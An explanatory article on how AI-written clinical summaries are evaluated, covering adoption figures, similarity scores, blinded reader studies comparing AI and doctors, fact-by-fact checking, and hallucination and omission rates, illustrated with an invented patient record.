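# Evaluating AI-Written Clinical Summaries: Average Scores, Faithfulness and Consistency

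## Clinical summaries and the ways they fail

A clinical summary condenses a patient's notes, test results or recorded consultation for use in that patient's care. The original material is called the source record. Doctors and nurses have long written these summaries themselves, but hospitals now give part of the work to large language models (LLMs), the text-generating systems behind products such as ChatGPT. Hospitals usually run these models inside the electronic health record, the software that holds each patient's chart.

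A good summary for one reader can be a poor one for another. Bednarczyk, Reichenpfader and colleagues, in *Scientific Evidence for Clinical Text Summarization Using Large Language Models*, reviewed 30 studies from 2019 to mid-2024 and argued that a summary has to suit its intended audience, so its purpose must be clearly defined first. Only 16 of the 30 specified the audience.

### Kinds of summary and their readers

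An ambient scribe is a program that listens to a consultation and drafts the visit note. The clinician then reads, corrects and signs the draft. At the next visit, that clinician or a colleague uses the note to decide whether the treatment is working and what to change. *For the record*, a review of voice tools in dentistry and wider healthcare, separates transcription from writing the note. Transcription only has to be true to what people said, while turning the transcript into a note takes judgement about what is relevant and what can safely be left out. The general practitioners in *Ambient scribe in general practice* adjusted nearly every draft, and almost all the doctors had to type the physical examination themselves, perhaps because doctors seldom say aloud everything they find.

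A radiology report has a long section of findings and a short closing section, the impression, which gives the radiologist's conclusions. The doctor who ordered the scan reads the impression, and sometimes little else, before deciding whether to treat, refer or scan again. Researchers have studied this kind of summary most. It was the task in 12 of the 30 studies Bednarczyk and colleagues reviewed, compared with three studies on summarizing hospital stays. Much of the older evidence is therefore about shortening a single document.

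An emergency encounter summary records the patient's complaint, tests and treatment during one visit to an emergency department, and where the patient went next. The ward team or the family doctor reads it to decide which tests to repeat, which results to follow up and how soon to see the patient.

When a patient leaves hospital, a clinician writes a discharge summary with diagnoses, medications, allergies and results. Its narrative section, the brief hospital course, describes what happened during the stay. Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026), in *OmitEHR*, point out that clinicians write this section freely, while the others often follow templates. Writing it is laborious because, as *Real-World Implementation of Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Discharge Summaries* explains, the facts are scattered across admission notes, ward-round entries, operation notes and results, and often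 a single clinician who did not see everything has to assemble them. The family doctor or the next hospital then uses this narrative to decide which medicines to continue and what follow-up to arrange.

A chart summary condenses months or years of notes for a clinician who is about to see the patient, possibly for the first time. The clinician uses it to decide what to ask, examine and order. Epic is the largest American supplier of electronic health records. Its *AI for Clinicians* describes a version for hospital wards that highlights recent changes, as well as end-of-shift notes that AI drafts for nurses.

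### How widely clinicians use them

Epic reported in February 2026 that clinicians were using its chart summaries more than 16 million times a month, nearly three times as often as in November 2025. By August, more than 300 healthcare organisations were using the summaries, and clinicians in more than 70 specialties were using Epic's own ambient scribe, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic expands AI ambitions with agent platform, Cosmos-powered predictions and workflow automation* (2026).

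Some hospitals have built their own tools. Stanford Medicine's ChatEHR lets clinicians ask questions about a patient's chart. In *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center*, Shah, Ambers and colleagues (2026) found that summaries were the most common request, at about 30% of queries. ChatEHR had more than 3,400 active users and 150,000 sessions as of July 2026, according to Shah Lab's *ChatEHR* page. Yeh, Gao and colleagues (2026) report in *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* that Scout, a similar tool at Duke University, had 2,635 users and completed 80,465 tasks in its first eleven months, only some of them summaries.

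Ambient scribes have spread further, at least as measured by hospital adoption. Researchers at Emory University's Rollins School of Public Health found that 62% of 2,784 American hospitals on Epic's software had adopted one by 2025. But many clinicians at a hospital with a scribe may rarely use it. Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in EHR Documentation Time* reports that, of more than 1,800 clinicians with scribes, only 32% used them in over half of their visits. In an American Medical Association survey of nearly 1,700 physicians, 28% said they used AI to generate chart summaries and 30% said they used it for discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes (O'Reilly, 2026, *More than 80% of physicians use AI professionally*).

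Usage figures don't measure whether the summaries are correct, and neither do some of the trials. In February 2026 the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) began a 90-day randomised trial of Epic's chart summaries with 284 outpatient clinicians, before a system-wide launch. The outcomes in UCLA's *Epic Generative Artificial Intelligence Chart Summarization Tool to Reduce Ambulatory Provider Cognitive Task Load* are the clinicians' self-reported task load, time in the record, job fulfilment, usability, satisfaction, productivity and patient experience, none of which involves checking a summary against the patient's chart.

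### How a language model makes a summary

The software first selects its source material. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (Kahl, Frieden and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of Epic's tool that drew on hospital discharge summaries, emergency physicians' notes and outpatient physicians' notes. ChatEHR asks the user to choose the data sources and a time range. Scout searches the chart in several steps and links each claim in its answer to the supporting note or result.

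The selected text then has to fit an input limit. Developers measure length in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The tool in the study by Kahl and colleagues, which dates from 2024, allowed 8,192 tokens for input and output together, or roughly 6,000 English words, and one physician complained that this left room for only two notes. Current models accept far more, but a product can still impose a tight limit. Tundra Space's *An Evaluation of Epic EHR AI Outpatient Chart Summarization*, a copy of the UCLA trial's registry entry, gives a cap of 24,000 characters or 30 notes. ChatEHR sends a long record to a model with a larger input limit and, if the record is still too long, splits it into pieces and processes them in parallel. Splitting the record could lose a link between two facts in different pieces.

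Cost also narrows the selection. Scout tasks that searched a patient's entire history cost a median of $1.51, compared with $0.13 for a 30-day window. Between May and July 2026, Duke replaced the all-time option with a two-year one. The tool would then miss an allergy last noted three years ago unless it also reads the chart's separate allergy list.

Finally, the model writes the summary from the selected text and a prompt, which is an instruction describing the kind of summary wanted. Epic's 2024 tool used one fixed prompt for both emergency physicians and primary care doctors, although the two groups look for different things in a chart. The model uses the prompt and the notes to compute a probability for every token that could come first, and the software draws one token according to those probabilities. The software adds that token to the text, the model computes new probabilities for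 the next one, and the cycle repeats until the summary ends. After the words "allergic to", for instance, "penicillin" might have a probability of 97% and "amoxicillin" 2%. Drawing tokens this way is called sampling, and it can produce different summaries from the same notes.

A summary produced this way is abstractive, meaning its sentences are new. The older extractive method copies whole sentences from the notes, so it can omit information or remove its context but has little room to invent any. An abstractive summary can have all three faults. The writing cycle doesn't compare the finished text with the record, so developers have to add that check separately.

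### One invented record of ten facts

Mrs Hale is an invented patient. Her source record contains ten facts, and a language model has drafted this brief hospital course from it:

> A 74-year-old woman presented with three days of fever and cough. CT showed pneumonia in the right lower lung. Bronchoscopy was normal. She completed five days of levofloxacin in hospital. Haemoglobin was 12.8 g/dL. She has atrial fibrillation. She is allergic to penicillin (anaphylaxis).

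| No. | Fact in the source record | In the draft |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Mrs Hale, 74, came to hospital after three days of fever and cough | Correct |
| 2 | A CT scan showed pneumonia in the right lower lung | Correct |
| 3 | The same scan showed a 9 mm nodule in the left lung; the radiologist advised a repeat scan in three months | Absent |
| 4 | She has atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that raises the risk of stroke | Correct |
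| 5 | She takes apixaban, an anticoagulant (a drug that prevents blood clots), 5 mg twice a day | Absent |
| 6 | She is allergic to penicillin, which once caused anaphylaxis, a life-threatening reaction | Correct |
| 7 | She received the antibiotic levofloxacin for five days and finished the course in hospital | Correct |
| 8 | Her haemoglobin was 10.8 g/dL, which is below normal | Wrong value |
| 9 | She thinks she caught the infection from her grandson | Absent |
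| 10 | She slept badly on the second night | Absent |

Faithfulness is the degree to which the source record supports the summary. The record supports five of the draft's seven statements, so a simple count gives 5/7, or 71%. This count ignores omissions, so the missing apixaban does not lower it, and a draft containing only the sentence "She had pneumonia" would score 100%.

The other two statements are unsupported. Shah and colleagues divide unsupported statements into two classes. A hallucination has no basis in the source text, like the bronchoscopy (a camera examination of the airways) that Mrs Hale never had. An inaccuracy contradicts the source text, as the haemoglobin value does. *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries*, a study from the University of California, San Francisco, also counts the two separately, but Lin and colleagues define a hallucination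 as any statement that the record does not support, which would include both errors. Published hallucination rates should therefore be accompanied by the definition used.

Some unsupported statements are harder to spot because the record mentions everything they refer to. *Generative AI for Establishing the Chief Complaint* gives the example of a patient who says "I think this is anxiety" and a summary that attributes the symptoms to anxiety. Similarly, the draft on Mrs Hale would have presented her guess (fact 9) as a finding if it had stated that she caught pneumonia from her grandson.

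An omission is clinically important information in the source record that is missing from the summary. Four facts are absent from the draft, but only the nodule and the apixaban are omissions. A summary should leave out minor details such as the bad night. Without the nodule, nobody may book the repeat scan. Without the apixaban, a doctor who reads that the patient has atrial fibrillation could prescribe a second anticoagulant. The wrong haemoglobin makes this omission worse, because a low value in a patient on an anticoagulant can indicate bleeding, and the draft shows neither the low value nor the anticoagulant.

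Lin and colleagues note that omissions are harder to detect than hallucinations because there is no fixed list of claims to check, so a reviewer has to go through the chart and decide what mattered. Reviewers can disagree about that. Stanford University (2026) describes an AI-drafted summary that correctly recorded a patient's switch from intravenous to oral antibiotics but left out that the patient had already finished a nine-day course of treatment and was taking the oral drug to prevent infection, because of an unrelated condition. One physician judged the draft likely to cause moderate harm, but independent reviewers saw no risk. Omissions can also arise at different points in the process. The apixaban may have been in a note that the software never selected, or the model may have received the information and still left it out, which physicians in the study by Kahl and colleagues often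 reported of other facts.

An average score is the mean or median rating of many summaries. If clinicians rate ten drafts from 1 to 5 and give Mrs Hale's a 2 and the other nine a 5, the mean is 4.7. A second system with seven 5s and three 4s has the same mean, but none of its drafts is as bad as Mrs Hale's.

Consistency is the general term for getting equally good summaries across repeated runs, prompts and kinds of record. Repeatability is agreement between outputs when the same input is run again under the same conditions. If only seven of ten drafts from Mrs Hale's record mention the apixaban, repeatability on that fact is poor. Reproducibility is agreement when one stated condition changes, such as the wording of the prompt. A system can do well on both and still be inconsistent across records, for example if it reliably summarises Mrs Hale's five-day stay but omits the medication list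 of a patient who stayed for two months.

### Three views and five questions

Some people think AI-written clinical summaries should be judged by their average quality compared with doctors' summaries, which also contain errors. Others apply a stricter test: every statement must match the record, and the summary must include every important fact. A third group considers a system safe only if it does equally well on every run and every kind of record. The three groups disagree on five questions: whether quality changes with the kind and length of the record, whether omissions are more dangerous than invented statements, whether the scores can be trusted, whether clinicians catch the errors when they review a draft, and whether a limit on errors can replace an average score.

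## The view that average quality compared with doctors is the right test

If no AI drafts Mrs Hale's discharge summary, a busy doctor writes it, and that doctor may forget the apixaban too. A hospital will get some bad summaries either way. People who favour judging by averages therefore ask whether the tool does at least as well as doctors over many patients. Isaac Kohane, a physician and informatics researcher at Harvard, argued more generally in *Compared with What?*, a 2024 essay in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, that people should measure medical AI against the health care patients actually get, rather than against an ideal.

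Suppose doctors leave an important fact out of 20 summaries in every 100, and an AI does so in 12 of every 100. A hospital that rejects the AI because 12 is too many ends up with eight more incomplete summaries per 100 patients. Some of the AI's 12 failures may involve patients for whom a doctor would have written a complete summary, but more patients gain than lose. The argument requires the hospital to know how often its doctors err and to weight errors in its score roughly by the harm they do.

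### Errors in doctors' own notes

*A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) uses a published estimate that clinicians' notes contain at least one error and four omissions on average. The estimate covers clinical notes in general, and the number of omissions depends heavily on what the reviewers thought a note should include.

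*Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (2018) reports 163 errors in 75 signed discharge summaries, or about 2.2 each. Doctors had dictated the summaries, software had transcribed them, and professional transcriptionists had corrected the text before the doctors signed it. About 70% of the errors were slips in ordinary English. The other 49 affected clinical information such as diagnoses, medications and examination findings, or roughly two for every three summaries. The study counted wrong, added and dropped words, which can't include facts the doctors never dictated, so the true number of faults was probably higher.

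According to *Expert-Rated Documentary Quality of AI-Assisted Hospital Discharge Reports*, more than fifteen years of research has found that conventional discharge reports are often incomplete, arrive late or lack a usable plan for after the hospital stay.

Doctors' summaries are therefore far from perfect, but these figures aren't directly comparable with an AI's published error rate because the studies count different things. A fair comparison has to measure both kinds of summary in the same way.

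### Scoring a summary by its resemblance to a reference

The cheapest measurement is automatic. Software compares the AI's text with a reference summary, a clinician-written summary that serves as the standard. The best-known score, ROUGE (recall-oriented understudy for gisting evaluation), counts shared words and phrases. In its basic form:

ROUGE-N = (sequences of N words that appear in both texts) ÷ (sequences of N words in the reference summary)

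ROUGE-1 counts single words and ROUGE-2 counts pairs of adjacent words. ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both texts, even with other words in between. Many researchers also divide the overlap by the length of the AI's text and combine the two results, so that a long summary can't score well just by including everything.

A reference summary for Mrs Hale includes the sentence "Haemoglobin was 10.8 g/dL", but the AI draft has "Haemoglobin was 12.8 g/dL". Three of the four reference words match, so ROUGE-1 is 0.75. One of the three word pairs matches ("Haemoglobin was"), so ROUGE-2 is 0.33. If another draft had "Blood tests showed anaemia", which is true, it would score zero on both because it shares no words with the reference.

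BERTScore is meant to fix this by comparing meanings. It uses BERT, an older language model that turns each word into a list of numbers, called an embedding, which depends on the words around it. Words with related meanings tend to have similar embeddings. For every word in the reference, the software finds the most similar word in the AI's text, and the average of those similarities is the recall. Precision is calculated the same way, but starting from each word in the AI's text. "Anaemia" can then raise the score somewhat because it is related to "haemoglobin". But 12.8 and 10.8 are both numbers in the same position in the same sentence, so the false value would probably still lower the score very little.

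A more basic problem with using either score to compare AI with doctors is that the reference may be the doctor's own summary. The doctor's summary then scores a perfect 1 by definition, and the AI's can at best match it.

Hartman, Zhang and colleagues avoided that problem in *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes* (2024). They worked with the notes that a New York emergency department sends to the ward when it admits a patient. An informatics specialist and three emergency physicians spent 200 hours improving existing notes. The team trained a model on data from 1,500 of the patients and kept 100 for testing, with the improved notes as the reference. The AI's notes scored much higher than the physicians' original notes on ROUGE-2 (0.322 against 0.088) and also scored higher on BERTScore precision (0.859 against 0.796).

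The same three physicians then read both versions for 50 patients and rated them from 1 to 5. This time the original notes scored higher, with 4.36 against 4.04 for usefulness, 4.16 against 4.00 for completeness and 4.50 against 4.06 for patient safety. The results probably reversed because the model had trained on notes edited in the same way as the reference and had learned their wording and layout, while the physicians who wrote the originals had no such training. Similarity scores are useful for comparing versions of one model during development, but this result is a strong reason not to use them to decide whether an AI writes better summaries than a doctor.

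### Blinded reader studies

In a reader study, researchers collect summaries by doctors and by the AI, remove anything that identifies the author and shuffle the order. Clinicians then score each summary, usually from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent), for qualities such as completeness. The best designs have both versions for every patient, so researchers can compare scores within each pair, and a difficult patient counts equally for the doctor and the AI.

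Van Veen and colleagues made this approach prominent in 2024 with *Adapted Large Language Models Can Outperform Medical Experts in Clinical Text Summarization*. They adapted eight language models to clinical text, and physicians preferred the AI's summaries more often than not, according to Stanford HAI's *AI can outperform humans writing medical summaries*. The figure usually quoted is 81%, the share of cases in which the best models equalled or beat the experts. It combines 45% ties with 36% wins, and the experts won the remaining 19%.

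The source texts were fairly short: radiology reports, patients' questions, progress notes and conversations between doctors and patients. *Expert-Rated Documentary Quality of AI-Assisted Hospital Discharge Reports* cautions that the result may not apply to discharge reports, which draw on many documents. The models are also long out of date, but later studies of whole hospital stays adapted the rating scale.

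### When the AI came out ahead

The largest recent comparison, from London, is also the most favourable to AI. Goldsmith, Arribas and colleagues published it in November 2026 as *Clinician Acceptance of Large Language Model–Generated Discharge Summaries*. In an earlier paper, *Real-World Implementation of Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Discharge Summaries*, the same group had developed a template-based prompt on 43 hospital stays and tested it on nine. The new study covered 1,294 real stays. Half had a summary by GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, and half had the clinician's original summary. Twelve doctors who routinely write discharge summaries assessed them without knowing whether AI or a clinician had written them.

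Imperial College London's *Could AI improve discharge summaries* reports that doctors would have signed off 92% of the AI's summaries with only minor changes, compared with 70% of those written by clinicians. At those rates, about 80 in every 1,000 AI summaries would need more than minor changes, compared with 300 by clinicians. The AI's summaries were also rated higher for accuracy, completeness, clarity and tone.

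Yesil (2026), in *AI discharge summaries outperform doctors in London trial*, adds that this was a noninferiority study. In that design, researchers decide beforehand how much worse than doctors the AI may be, and declare it noninferior only if the data rule out a larger shortfall. The AI met that standard and outperformed the clinicians by 22 percentage points. On the scale for potential harm from missing or incorrect information, 26.2% of AI summaries scored 3 or more, against 45.1% of clinicians' summaries. For post-discharge plans, the figures were 26.8% and 51.5%.

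These numbers are the best argument for judging by averages, because a hospital that waited for a flawless tool would have kept using the summaries with more potential for harm. But an average comparison can leave a lot unsettled. About one AI summary in four still reached 3 on the harm scale. The median stay was only three days, and the doctors reviewed old cases, so no family doctor or patient relied on an AI summary.

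In a smaller American study of longer hospital stays, researchers at Stony Brook University gave GPT-5.2 the records of 60 hospitalisations, and physician reviewers preferred its summaries 95% of the time, as Spangler (2026) reported in *Study: AI could make docs' work easier and better*. The AI made fewer clinically relevant omissions than the doctors, but the reviewers' estimates of harm did not differ significantly between the two. The preference therefore seems to have come largely from clearer and more usable writing.

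Emergency physicians often open a patient's note with a "one-liner", a sentence giving the patient's age, relevant history and complaint. *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments* (Golchini, Mehandru and colleagues, 2026) compared physicians' one-liners with ones that GPT-4o wrote from the notes of the patient's last hospital admission. Twenty-one emergency physicians rated 99 pairs. GPT-4o's one-liners averaged 4.18 for accuracy against 3.40 for physicians', 3.69 against 3.25 for completeness and 3.88 against 3.21 for clinical utility. Only one physician rated each pair, so the researchers used a statistical model to account for some raters being stricter than others.

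The preferences were much closer than the ratings. Raters chose the AI's sentence in 50 cases and the physician's in 38, with 11 ties. Excluding ties, they preferred the AI's sentence 56.8% of the time (95% confidence interval 46.4% to 66.7%). That range includes 50%, so chance alone could explain the lead.

The comparison also favoured the AI because the original physicians had met the patient, while the raters saw only the notes that the AI had received. If a patient had told her physician that she stopped her blood thinner last week, and the physician wrote that down, a rater could find nothing in the notes to support it. The researchers excluded 12 evaluations in which the two sentences were about different complaints, but they still describe their results as likely upper bounds on the AI's advantage. The result also depended on the prompt. Without examples, the model kept assigning old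 events to the current visit, so they added physicians' one-liners from three similar cases.

### When doctors stayed slightly ahead

Shemtob, Nouri and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, gave their raters the full record. To protect patients' privacy, seven British general practitioners invented 70 records, each with ten visits over at least two years. For each record, GPT-4 and a doctor who had not seen it before followed the same instruction to write a summary of about 100 words. Three other doctors from the group then scored both summaries.

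The doctors' summaries averaged 7.39 out of 10 and the AI's 7.00, a small but statistically significant difference, though the AI scored higher for 25 of the 70 records. Raters noted 11 inaccuracies in the AI's summaries and 12 in the doctors'. The doctors needed a median of seven minutes just to read a record before writing, and a standard appointment in British general practice lasts ten. GPT-4 took 16 seconds to produce a summary. Shemtob and colleagues argue that matching doctors' quality may be enough to justify using the AI, because doctors could spend the time saved on the patient.

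Despite the blinding, raters in this study identified the author correctly about 90% of the time, so any bias for or against AI could have affected their scores.

The results in London and in primary care may differ partly because the doctors had different tasks. The London study compared the AI's summaries with ones that clinicians had written during ordinary work. In primary care, the general practitioners had attended workshops on the task, agreed on an approach and knew that colleagues would rate the result. Kohane's question applies here too. A hospital that wants to know whether an AI would improve its summaries needs to compare the AI's summaries with its own everyday ones, but a better result than those doesn't show that the AI writes better than a careful doctor with enough time.

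### A tie in the Netherlands

In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues (2026) tested Epic's tool for drafting the brief hospital course at a university hospital in Groningen. Of 1,065 patients discharged in one week of April 2025, 300 had a finished letter from a physician. The researchers excluded eight, six of them because the tool failed to generate a summary, which left 292 pairs from 16 departments. GPT-4o wrote all the AI versions from one standard prompt, and nobody edited them. Two clinicians from a group of eight rated each pair on three qualities adapted from Van Veen and colleagues, and the researchers added up the three scores.

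| Measure | AI | Physicians |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Completeness (median, 1 to 5) | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| Correctness (median, 1 to 5) | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Conciseness (median, 1 to 5) | 5.0 | 4.5 |
| Total (median, 3 to 15) | 14.0 | 14.0 |
| Both raters would trust it | 85.3% | 95.5% |
| Mean length in words (standard deviation) | 124 (19) | 204 (114) |

The medians of the three qualities add up to 14.5 in each column, while the median total is 14.0. These figures are consistent, because the median of a set of sums can differ from the sum of the medians. The differences in completeness and conciseness were statistically significant, but those in correctness and the total were not.

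The total scores tied because the AI summaries lost about as much on completeness as they gained on conciseness. Two summaries of Mrs Hale's stay, both free of false statements, could each total 13 out of 15. One is brief but leaves out the apixaban and the lung nodule, and a rater gives it 3 for completeness, 5 for correctness and 5 for conciseness. The other has every important fact but repeats itself at length, and gets 5, 5 and 3. The first could lead a doctor to prescribe a second anticoagulant, whereas the second would take an extra minute to read.

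Adding the scores gives a point lost for missing information the same weight as a point lost for surplus words. With equal weights, the AI and the physicians tie. If completeness counted double, a summary with the AI's three median scores would get 19 out of 20, slightly less than the 19.5 for one with the physicians' median scores.

The raters were also asked whether they would trust each summary for routine clinical use, and this time the physicians' summaries did better. Both raters trusted 95.5% of the physicians' summaries and 85.3% of the AI's. They both rejected nine of the AI's and none of the physicians'. Mehri and colleagues suggest that raters may have trusted the AI's summaries less because they recognised the style of AI text. Missing facts could also explain part of the gap. Twenty of the AI's summaries scored 2 or less for completeness, of which ten lacked the clinical course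 and nine lacked the management plan. Even if all 20 had scored 1, the median would still be 4.5.

Raters did not have the patient's chart. They could notice that one summary mentioned a drug and the other didn't, but they would have missed a fact absent from both, or a plausible invention. Their reporting no hallucinations is therefore weak evidence that there were none. Mehri and colleagues reply that family doctors also read discharge summaries without the hospital's chart. That is a fair point about whether a summary is usable, but it doesn't help establish whether the summary is accurate.

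The AI's summaries varied far less in length than the physicians'. The standard deviation, which measures spread around the mean, was 19 words for the AI and 114 for the physicians. The AI's summaries ran from 68 to 176 words, and the physicians' from 40 to 966. A family doctor might welcome this consistency, because they wouldn't have to search a 966-word summary for the plan or rely on a 40-word one. But the AI used at most 176 words for the stay that one physician described in 966. Some of the physician's extra words may have been padding, and some may have described the complications of a difficult case.

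### Whether clinicians would accept the exchange

Defenders of the total score can answer that brevity is worth some missing detail. A family doctor may read a 124-word summary carefully but skim a 204-word one, and a fact the doctor skips doesn't help the patient. The same trade-off appeared outside Groningen. *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* compared narratives for 100 randomly selected stays of three to six days in San Francisco. According to the urgent-care journal JUCM, overall quality did not differ significantly, and the AI's versions were more concise and coherent but less comprehensive.

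The primary care study offers some support for this reply. The trade-off there was reversed, with the AI less likely than doctors to omit important information but including more that raters considered superfluous. Raters agreed that a summary was free of superfluous information in 91.9% of their ratings of doctors' summaries and 40.5% of their ratings of the AI's. They gave the doctors' summaries the higher overall score despite the more frequent omissions. These raters, who were general practitioners, seem to have been willing to lose a few facts for a more concise text, although other qualities also affected their scores. The trust ratings in Groningen suggest the opposite preference, since clinicians there had more confidence in the longer, fuller summaries.

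Another reply is that the comparison should use the summary a doctor signs after editing the AI's draft. In *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation*, a pilot randomised trial from October 2026 with simulated cases, unedited AI documents scored lowest in most domains, while drafts edited by a clinician scored highest overall, with a mean of 7.8 out of 10 for discharge summaries. Editing can restore a missing fact if the doctor notices it is missing. A hospital willing to accept somewhat less complete summaries for brevity could still choose its scoring weights before the study begins and publish the completeness scores separately from the total.

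## The view that every statement must match the record

Some people want every statement in a summary to match the record because clinicians act on single statements. For example, a doctor who reads that a patient takes 10 mg of apixaban twice a day will probably prescribe 10 mg. If the real dose is 5 mg, the patient now gets double the amount of a drug that can cause bleeding, however good the rest of the summary was. A good average score gives a hospital little information about individual errors like this.

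A pilot at the University of California, Davis shows how a score can hide such a sentence. In July and August 2024, 31 physicians tried an ambient scribe and reviewed 356 of its drafts, usually on the day of the visit. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) lists some of the errors. One draft told a patient with ankle pain to start aspirin, which the physician had not proposed. Another gave a wrong dose in the treatment plan, and a third wrongly stated that the patient had diabetes. Nineteen drafts (5.3%) had an error that the physician rated 4 or 5 on a 0-to-5 scale of potential harm.

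The median quality score was nevertheless 4.0 out of 4. A draft earned one point for each of four kinds of error it avoided (misplaced material, omissions, hallucinations and bias) and lost 0.2 points for every step of severity. A draft whose only fault was one hallucination of the worst kind would still score 3 out of 4.

### Checking a summary fact by fact

The alternative is to check each statement separately. Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025), in *VeriFact*, describe a system from Stanford that does this automatically, in four steps:

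1. A language model splits the summary into atomic claims, which are short sentences that each assert one thing.
2. The software splits the patient's notes in the same way and searches them for the facts closest to each claim in meaning or wording. A second model then ranks the results by relevance.
3. An AI judge, which is a language model used to check another model's text, compares the claim with those facts. It labels the claim Supported, Not Supported (the record contradicts it or backs only part of it) or Not Addressed (the record doesn't mention it).
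4. The software divides the number of supported claims by the total.

Mrs Hale's draft scored 71% when each statement counted once. Splitting the statements into atomic claims raises the score to 85%, although the draft has the same two errors. "She completed five days of levofloxacin in hospital" becomes three claims: she received levofloxacin, the course lasted five days, and she finished it in hospital. The opening sentence becomes four claims, and the penicillin allergy becomes two. The record supports 11 of the resulting 13 claims. The haemoglobin value is Not Supported and the bronchoscopy is Not Addressed. Two published scores are therefore comparable only if the researchers split their summaries in the same way.

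The supported share is also an average, so it has the weakness that supporters of this view object to. The list of failed claims is more useful. Chung and colleagues give the example of a 77-year-old man with an infected bile duct, whose AI-written summary had 27 of its 30 claims (90%) supported by the record. One of the failed claims was that doctors had put him on a breathing tube because of worsening septic shock. According to the nurses' notes, they had done it for a procedure and removed the tube soon afterwards. A family doctor who read the summary would have thought he had been much sicker than he was.

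### How well VeriFact agrees with clinicians

Chung and colleagues tested the system on 100 patients from MIMIC-III, a public database of anonymised American hospital records. Each patient had two brief hospital courses, the original by a doctor and a new one by Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta. Together these yielded 13,290 statements, some atomic claims and some whole sentences. Three clinicians from a group of 25 labelled each statement, which took 1,618 hours in total. The majority label became the standard, and additional physicians decided cases without a majority.

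For AI-written summaries, VeriFact matched this standard on 88.8% of atomic claims and 92.7% of sentences. Clinicians agreed with one another on 88.5% and 84.7%. Chung and colleagues take this as a sign that the system checks facts better than the average clinician, but they are comparing VeriFact's agreement with the standard to clinicians' agreement with one another. If two clinicians are each right 94% of the time and make their mistakes independently, they will agree only about 89% of the time, because either can be wrong. On the same assumption, a typical clinician would match the standard on about 94% of atomic claims and 92% of sentences. VeriFact therefore seems to be about as good as one clinician on sentences and somewhat worse on atomic claims.

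The clinicians' disagreements are a bigger problem for a strict rule. Among statements that at least one of the three labelled Not Supported, agreement was between 31% and 34%. When one clinician differs from the other two, one of the three pairs agrees, which is 33%, so the typical case was probably a two-to-one split. Some of the lone objectors may have been wrong, but others may have been the only one to find the right page in a long chart, and the majority vote would have overruled them. A hospital can't easily require every statement to match the record if three clinicians with the same record often disagree about which statements fail.

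The software can also fail to retrieve the relevant part of the record. Agreement with the clinicians rose as VeriFact retrieved more facts for each claim, and it was still rising at 50, the most the hardware allowed. Splitting a summary into claims causes other errors. One AI-written summary listed several tests, including a heart ultrasound, and then several conditions that the tests had ruled out, including an infection around the eye. The splitting step turned this into the nonsensical claim that the heart ultrasound showed no eye infection.

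Some developers avoid using a language model as the judge. Zeba, Al Mamun and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Healthcare LLMs with Granular Fact-Checking and Domain-Specific Adaptation*, built a checker that compares numbers, dates and negations by fixed rules, so the same claim always gets the same verdict. On 3,786 claims from 104 summaries, it had a precision of 0.89 (the share of its positive verdicts that were right) and a recall of 0.82 (the share of actual positives it found).

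None of these checks would detect that Mrs Hale's apixaban is missing from the summary. Detecting an omission requires checking the summary for the facts it should contain. In *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (2025), clinicians first list the key facts, and several language models then vote on whether the summary includes them.

### Asgari's 18 experiments

Human reviewers can also check notes sentence by sentence, though it takes many of them. Asgari and colleagues recruited 50 doctors to check notes that GPT-4 had written, mostly from transcripts of mock primary care consultations. The team ran 18 experiments with different prompts and workflows, each on 25 transcripts, which produced 450 notes with 12,999 sentences. Two doctors checked every sentence of each note against the transcript and marked unsupported ones as hallucinations. The doctors also checked the 49,590 transcript sentences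 and marked the clinically relevant ones that the notes had left out. A senior clinician settled disagreements. An error was major if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number | 191 | 1,712 |
| Share of sentences | 1.47% of note sentences | 3.45% of transcript sentences |
| Graded major | 84 (44%) | 286 (16.7%) |
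| Average per note | 0.42 | 3.8 |
| Major errors per note | 0.19 | 0.64 |

There were about nine omissions for every hallucination when both are divided by the number of notes, as in the last two rows. Comparing the two percentages directly gives a ratio of only two or three, because they have different denominators.

Of the 191 hallucinations, 82 were fabrications and 56 were negations of something the transcript supported. Another 33 mixed up unrelated topics, and 20 gave a cause nobody had stated. Major hallucinations were most common in the plan, the part of the note that contains instructions for colleagues and patients.

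Changing the prompt had large effects:

| Experiment (25 notes each) | Hallucinations | Major omissions | Minor omissions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3: structured prompt | 9 (4 major) | 24 | 114 |
| 8: revised structured prompt | 1 major | 10 | 74 |
| 5: facts extracted before writing | 54 (25 major) | 47 | 188 |
| 6: output in fixed fields | 4 | 61 | 130 |
| 11: fixed fields, revised prompt | 3 (2 major) | 0 | 54 |

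The prompt in experiment 3 included the warning that "every decision you take is life or death". Experiment 8 replaced the warning with more practical instructions, such as to list each medicine with its dose and frequency, to include important negative findings, and to write "unknown" when the transcript did not give a problem's status. Experiment 5 had the model list the facts in the transcript before writing the note. This made every kind of error more common, even though checkers such as VeriFact also work from lists of facts. The 25 notes from that experiment contained 54 of the study's 191 hallucinations.

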